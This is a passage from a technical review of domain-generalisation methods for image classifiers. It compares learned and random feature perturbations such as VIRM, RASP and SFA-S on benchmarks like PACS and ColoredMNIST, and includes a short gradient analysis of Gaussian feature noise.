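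The ablation suggests that the two largest gains came from different parts of the method. On Camelyon17, blending only the features in the top left cell raised accuracy to 78.3%. On FMoW, blending both parts gave 31.9%, slightly below ERM's 32.3%, and accuracy reached 35.9% only when the method also discarded features. Not all these gains require domain labels, since RSC, which also discards features but doesn't use domain labels, reached 77.0% on Camelyon17 in the same group's experiments.

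### Learned noise with an invariance penalty

VIRM (Zhu and colleagues) trains a small network to output a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each feature of each image. VIRM then adds Gaussian noise with these standard deviations to a random 80% of the features and keeps the class label. It uses domain labels in its invariance penalty, which is proportional to the variance of the average loss across source domains.

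Another term in the objective is

$$\frac12\sum_i\big(\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\big),$$

which is smallest when every $\sigma_i$ equals 1. This term pulls the learned noise towards white noise of variance 1, the default offset in SFA-S. Zhu and colleagues do not report how far the learned strengths end up from 1, and they did not compare them with fixed white noise. Their 3.3-point average gain over ERM on four benchmarks therefore does not show that learning the strengths helps.

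They measured the effects of the noise and the penalty separately on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in two classes. Colour matches the class in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in its three domains. The table gives accuracy (%) with each domain as the target.

| Training | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| Penalty only | 50.2 | 50.5 | 10.1 | 36.9 |
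| Learned noise only | 49.7 | 54.8 | 9.8 | 38.1 |
| Both | 50.6 | 59.7 | 10.1 | 40.1 |

The combination has the best average, but nearly all of its gain comes from one target domain. In the last domain, every version scores about 10%, the accuracy a classifier would get by relying on colour alone. Neither the noise nor the penalty removed the misleading correlation there. Applying the penalty to both the clean and the noisy features brought the average back down to 36.9%.

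### The case for random noise

The next table shows the gains on PACS, in percentage points, and the extra work in training. The random perturbation is DSU for CCFP and XDomainMix, MixStyle for RASP and VIRM, and white noise for DFP.

| Method | Domain labels | Gain over ERM | Gain over random perturbation | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASP | No | 6.4 | 1.0 | Up to five gradient steps at each of three positions |
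| CCFP | No | 3.0 | 2.5 | A second network and a second pass for each batch |
| GUIDE | No | 3.3 | – | A diffusion model, also needed at test time |
| DFP | Yes | 2.9 | 1.7 | A domain classifier and a second pass for each batch |
| XDomainMix | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | A domain classifier and feature scores |
| VIRM | Yes | 3.5 | 0.7 | A small network that sets the noise |

The five methods compared with both ERM and a random perturbation gain an average of 3.3 points over ERM but only 1.4 over the random perturbation. Random perturbations thus provide more than half of the benefit, even though all these results come from papers proposing the competing methods. Methods that use domain labels do not gain more than the others, but this is weak evidence about the labels themselves because the networks and baselines differ.

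Random noise is also much easier to use. SFA-S needs no second network, and Li and colleagues report that it trains as fast as ERM. It adds the noise at a late layer, so only the few layers after that process both clean and noisy features. RASP, by contrast, may need up to 15 extra passes through parts of the network for a single batch.

Random noise can also supplement a more elaborate method. Adding SFA-A to DDAIG raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points, even though DDAIG already uses domain labels and a trained image generator. Accuracy rose on all four PACS targets, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Adding it to EISNet raised accuracy on three targets but lowered it by 0.5 points on art paintings.

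*Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortcomings of random augmentation. It considers training that applies an image transformation chosen at random from a fixed set at each step. This variety helps generalisation, but some transformations pull the network's weights in opposite directions, so learning from one can erase what the network learned from another, a form of *catastrophic forgetting*. The paper finds that standard methods against forgetting generally do not solve the problem. It proposes keeping the random transformations but reducing the forgetting, which would avoid having to search for an adversarial transformation.

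It is less clear that Gaussian feature noise has this problem. Take the linear predictor with squared loss and residual $r$, and consider two opposite draws, $\xi$ and $-\xi$. Their gradients with respect to the weights $w$ are

$$-2\,(r\mp w^{\top}\xi)(z\pm\xi),$$

and the average of the two is

$$-2rz+2\,(w^{\top}\xi)\,\xi.$$

The first term is the gradient without noise, and the second reduces the predictor's reliance on the direction $\xi$. The conflicting parts cancel, so with a small learning rate the order of the draws hardly matters and the useful effect of the noise remains. The latest draws could still overwrite the effect of earlier ones if the learning rate is large or the noise is very strong. A simple test would be to compare SFA-S with and without averaging the weights over many training steps, because averaging should help more if the draws overwrite one another.
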